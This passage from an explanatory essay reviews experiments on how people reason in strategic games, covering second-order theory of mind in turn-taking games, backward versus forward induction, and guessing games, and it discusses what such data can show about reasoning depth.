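| 1 | A | A 3, E 1 | Turn 2 |
| 2 | E | A 4, E 3 | Turn 3 |
| 3 | A | A 1, E 4 | A 2, E 2 |

A should go on, because E will stop at turn 2 and A will get 4. To see this, A has to reason that E expects A to go on at turn 3, which would leave E with only 2. Psychologists call this second-order theory of mind, a belief about what someone else believes about one's own intentions. A player who misses this step may think E will go on in the hope of getting 4, and so take the 3 at once.

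In experiments by Hedden and Zhang, people predicted their opponent's move correctly in only 60 to 70 per cent of such games, even towards the end. Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, in *I Do Know What You Think I Think*, argue that performance depends on the instructions, the training and how experimenters ask for predictions.

An experiment in Groningen with 93 first-year psychology students supports this. After training, each student played 64 three-turn games against a computer. Some had trained on games that grew from one turn to three, others on three-turn games that did not require second-order reasoning. In the first 32 test games, about half the students had to predict the computer's move before making their own. Both the stepwise training and having to make predictions improved the students' choices, though the benefit of predicting largely disappeared once it was no longer required.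 Showing the payoffs as a marble run with trapdoors instead of in a table made no significant difference.

*Logic in the Lab* (2013) reports that, with such help, participants made the best possible decision in more than 90 per cent of games. But eye tracking showed that most of them reasoned forwards for as long as they could, rather than working backwards from the end. Like the players who followed the alphabet, they reached the predicted outcome by a different method, so correct choices alone do not show that anyone has carried out the rounds of an elimination.

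The depth of people's reasoning also changes with the opponent. *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* describes an experiment with the Mod game, in which players choose numbers arranged in a circle and score by choosing exactly one more than someone else. Participants who knew they faced computer opponents with second- and third-order theory of mind used up to fourth-order reasoning, and scored higher as a result. Repeated SR would eliminate no actions in this game, because every number is the best response to the one before it. Depth is therefore the number of steps a player takes round the circle rather than the number of actions eliminated.

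### What such data can test

A guess of 22 may come from someone who cannot reason further, or from someone who can but expects the others to guess about 33. If the others guess 33, 22 is an excellent choice and 0 is a poor one. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) separates these explanations with a two-player version. There the lower number always wins, so 0 is at least as good as any other guess whatever the opponent does. Players who choose another number therefore cannot justify it by what they expect the opponent to do. In larger groups, no guess has this advantage, so beliefs about the others matter.

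The same ambiguity affects turn-taking games. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) discusses an analysis in which people depart from backward induction in the Centipede game because they think the opponent may make a mistake or may be unable to look far enough ahead. In the Groningen experiment, students who had to predict the computer's move made choices inconsistent with their predictions in 191 of 1,504 games. In 122 of these they stopped at once. Many took a certain 3 when, according to their prediction, they could have got 4, which may be caution rather than a failure to reason.

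The data are even harder to interpret when players face surprising moves. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had people play against a computer that often departed from backward induction at the start. The participants knew that the computer was choosing its best moves given some belief about the participants' plans. On the whole, they seemed to use forward induction, treating the computer's first move as evidence of how it would play later. But Ghosh and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because the participants may instead have been guessing how much risk the computer would take.

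Games in which each player moves only once avoid this complication, because nobody has to predict a player who has already done something unexpected. *King of the Hill* (2016) cites an argument by Itai Arieli and Robert Aumann that backward induction reasoning applies only to games of this kind. Failure in these games would be clearer evidence against people's ability to reason backwards than failure in the Centipede.

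The theorems about announcements describe what follows if players truthfully repeat a statement and everyone takes it in. None of these experiments could refute the theorems, but they bear on whether the theorems apply. They make it unlikely that people who meet in a laboratory share the procedure that private rehearsal requires, or trust one another to complete it. In *Logic in Play*, van Benthem (2017) accepts that in most games we do not know what type of player we are facing.

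The findings can also change what counts as good reasoning. Pacuit distinguishes between criticizing a player for choosing badly given the information they had and criticizing them for failing to reason their way to the proper information. Neither criticism applies to someone who guesses 22 and wins, even though an ideal player playing against other ideal players would have guessed 0.
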